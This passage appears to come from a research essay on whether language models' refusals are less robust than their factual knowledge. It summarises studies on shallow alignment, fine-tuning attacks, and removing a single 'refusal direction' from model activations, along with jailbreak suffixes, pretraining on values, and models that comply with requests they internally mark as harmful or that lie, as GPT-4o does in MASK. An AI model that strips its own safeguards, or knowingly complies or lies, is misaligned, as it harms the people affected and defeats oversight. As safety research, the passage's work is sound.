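The researchers also ran the reverse test on the base models. Llama 2 gave harmful responses to 68.6% of 330 requests, but to only 2.1% when they started its response with an apology and a refusal. For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining had already taught both models how a refusal usually continues, so safety training could get good results just by changing the opening words.

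Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model more than how to open with a refusal. People who write example conversations rarely write one in which the assistant starts to help and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice in recovering from one. This illustrates the reply in the comment thread, since the training score doesn't cover the cases an attacker will look for.

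Refusals are also easy to remove with further training. Qi and colleagues raised the attack success rate on Llama 2 from 1.5% to 87.9% with six training steps on a set of 100 harmful examples. They did not try to overwrite a fact with the same amount of training, though, and the implanted facts that Sutradhar and Roger tested show that training can change facts too.

Training can change how shallow refusals are. Qi and colleagues trained a model on responses that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made it more robust to several common attacks. *FalseReject* (2025) found that training on structured reasoning changed a model's predictions well beyond the first five tokens. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model assesses the conversation before it decides, and training changed its predictions mostly during that assessment.

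### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a second way in which refusal is fragile. In each of 13 chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, one direction in the model's internal activity controlled refusal. Removing it made the models comply with many harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a question about the health benefits of yoga.

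Removing the direction had little effect on knowledge. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 79.9% on a broad test of academic knowledge before the removal and 79.8% after. TruthfulQA scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family, perhaps because some of its questions, such as those about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, are close to subjects that models decline to discuss.

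The method favored this apparent separation between knowledge and refusal. Arditi and colleagues tested many candidate directions and chose one that removed refusals while changing other behavior as little as possible. They did not look for a direction that would remove correct answers while leaving refusals alone. Candidates for such a direction include the honesty signal that Zou and colleagues manipulated and the capitulation direction that Aamir and Bin Adil found. Refusal is therefore not the only behavior that a single direction can control.

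Later work also suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, although steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026) describes earlier research in which families of directions could control refusal. Still, refusal seems to depend on a small part of the model. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites one study that traced safety behavior in Llama models to 50 attention heads (components that move information between tokens), and another in which 5% of neurons accounted for over 90% of the causal effect.

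### Values that outlast refusals

If safety behavior is thin because developers add it late in training, they could try adding it earlier. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tried this with models of up to 3 billion parameters. They inserted short first-person comments into about a tenth of the pretraining documents, and each comment evaluated the text against a written set of principles. The comments appeared throughout pretraining for some models, only near the end for others, and never for the rest. All the models then went through the same later training.

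The researchers measured values with multiple-choice questions about the principles and with moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. They then disrupted the models by either removing the refusal direction or changing the marker that introduces the assistant's reply. Both changes destroyed jailbreak robustness in every model. Changing the marker barely affected the value scores. Removing the refusal direction lowered them, but models that had seen the comments from the start still scored best.

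Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples had a similar effect. The models complied with between 20% and 60% of plain harmful requests, up from about 2%. Value scores also fell, but the models with early comments still scored higher than the others. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples brought the compliance rate back to about 2%.

Refusals are therefore a poor measure of a model's values. Removing a model's refusals does not necessarily remove its preference for honest or harmless actions, and a model that refuses reliably may have no such preference. This weakens the link between jailbreaks and Yudkowsky's argument, which is about goals, because fragile refusals are not good evidence that an AI's goals are equally fragile.

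However, Minder and colleagues inferred values from the probabilities that models gave to fixed options, because small models often hedged or refused when they wrote freely. This is a weakness because a model could choose the approved option because it knows what the principles favor, without being inclined to act on them. In that case, knowledge is what survived, as the case for divergence predicts. A better test would be to remove the refusals from a larger model and observe what it does when it can act freely.

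### Whether scale favors facts

The premise about scale has the least support. Arditi and colleagues provide some evidence for it, because larger models were often no better protected than smaller ones after the researchers removed the refusal direction. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench requests. The researchers tested Llama 2 with and without its developers' default safety instructions.

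| Model family | Small | Middle | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (7, 14 and 72 billion) | 79.2% | 84.3% | 78.0% |
| Llama 2 without safety instructions (7, 13 and 70 billion) | 79.9% | 61.0% | 62.9% |
| Llama 2 with safety instructions (7, 13 and 70 billion) | 22.6% | 6.9% | 4.4% |

Qwen's rate hardly changed over a tenfold increase in size, but larger Llama 2 models were more robust, especially with the safety instructions. Because this attack edits the model itself, it is weak evidence of how size affects robustness to someone who can only write prompts. Howe et al. and Pal both found that refusals in Qwen2.5 became more robust to prompt attacks with size.

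Factual robustness also depends on training after pretraining. De Marez and colleagues found that larger models resisted pressure better than smaller ones only after instruction tuning. If this later training turns knowledge into a firm answer, factual robustness depends partly on the same kind of training that supposedly makes refusals weak.

In Minder and colleagues' version of the premise, scale strengthens whatever a model learns throughout pretraining, including values. They compared models that saw the comments from the start with models that saw them only at the end. On avoiding risky choices in the dilemmas, the advantage of starting early was about 4 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens and about 19 points for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion. On the hardest questions about the principles, it grew from about 7 to 14 points.

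For jailbreak robustness, by contrast, adding the comments only near the end of pretraining worked at least as well as including them from the start, and the difference hardly changed with scale. Scale may therefore affect values and refusals differently, although two training runs that differ in both size and data can't establish a trend.

### Rival explanations

Attackers may have tried harder to break refusals than factual answers. Arditi and colleagues note that many users and researchers have looked for ways around refusals, and the most intensive attacks described above allowed far more attempts per harmful request than per factual question. Nobody appears to have measured the total effort spent on either. One test would be to run the same automated search against both behaviors, in the same models and with the same budget. The gap should disappear if effort explains it, but remain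 and widen with model size if the case for divergence is right.

Companies may also increase pretraining faster than safety training. A larger model would then know more facts without having had proportionally more training in refusing. Researchers could test this by training several model sizes twice, once with a fixed amount of safety training and once with an amount that grows in proportion to pretraining. If the robustness of refusals keeps pace with that of factual answers only in the second set, the slower growth in safety training is the cause. Minder and colleagues provide some evidence against this explanation. When they varied the share of safety examples in later training from 0% to 60%, jailbreak robustness improved sharply as the share rose to 5% but only modestly beyond that. More examples of the same kind may therefore help little, though adding safety training might help more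 if the model were larger or the training were of a different kind.

The two might also scale differently because harmfulness has blurred boundaries, while most factual questions have one right answer. Zaremba and colleagues drew a similar distinction between clear and ambiguous rules. Most of the comparisons so far pair clear facts with unclear refusals. The missing combinations are clear refusals, such as never revealing a particular password, and vague factual questions, such as whether a disputed territory counts as a country. If clarity is the cause, the password rule should become more robust with size as clear facts do, and answers to the vague questions should lag behind. Under the case for divergence, even the clear refusal should lag if the model learned it late.

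Finally, larger models are better at general skills that attackers can exploit, such as following instructions and the in-context learning behind many-shot jailbreaking. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes shallow refusals to a model's tendency to stay consistent with the text it has already written, which is normally useful. If such abilities explain the gap, a larger model should also be more likely to state a falsehood when instructed to, and its disadvantage on refusals should disappear under attacks that contain no instruction or pattern to follow. If the argument that the two scale differently is right, facts should hold up better than refusals whether or not the attack contains an instruction or pattern. In the first MASK results, lying rose with training compute, which fits the instruction-following explanation, but that trend depended on the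 scoring.

### Knowing that a request is harmful and complying anyway

A model sometimes complies with a harmful request even though its internal activity still marks the request as harmful. Zou and colleagues tested Vicuna 13B, which refused 99% of harmful requests when they were asked plainly, 65% with a handwritten jailbreak, and 16% with an adversarial suffix. Under both attacks, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests with over 90% accuracy.

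In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found separate internal signals for harmfulness and refusal in the models they studied. At the end of the user's request, a model's internal activity reflected whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to accept it. A few tokens later, just before the reply, the activity reflected whether the model would refuse.

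When a model was asked whether a harmless request could cause harm, strengthening its harmfulness signal changed the answer from no to yes, while strengthening its refusal signal usually left the answer at no. Training models to accept harmful requests hardly changed their internal judgment of harm.

Attacks can impair a model's recognition of harm. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that successful jailbreaks weakened the harmfulness signal in most of the models it tested, and weakened it most in Vicuna 13B, the model Zou and colleagues used. *HARC* (2026) found that the two signals are partly separate in five model families, but that jailbreaks suppress both. These findings are compatible because a signal can weaken and still be stronger for harmful requests than for harmless ones. A classifier's accuracy also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses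 it. And since Zou and colleagues took their harmful and harmless requests from different datasets, the classifier may have partly detected differences in topic or style.

Suppose the model really does recognize that the request could cause harm, and would say so if asked, but complies anyway. By the definitions used here, its factual answer held and its refusal failed. But the difference is between what the model knows and what it does, rather than between factual and safety behavior. A model can fail the same way on a factual question, by knowing that the capital of Australia is Canberra and saying Sydney. GPT-4o's lies in the MASK tests are examples of this kind of failure.

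Scale may therefore strengthen a model's knowledge of facts and harm more reliably than its tendency to act on that knowledge. To test this, researchers could attack several sizes of one model family and record whether each model states a falsehood, whether it still knows the truth when asked neutrally afterwards, whether it complies with a harmful request, and whether it still recognizes the harm. If the original argument for divergence is right, larger models should improve more at avoiding false statements than at refusing harmful requests. If scale instead strengthens knowledge more than conduct, they should improve more at knowing the truth and recognizing harm than at either of those behaviors.
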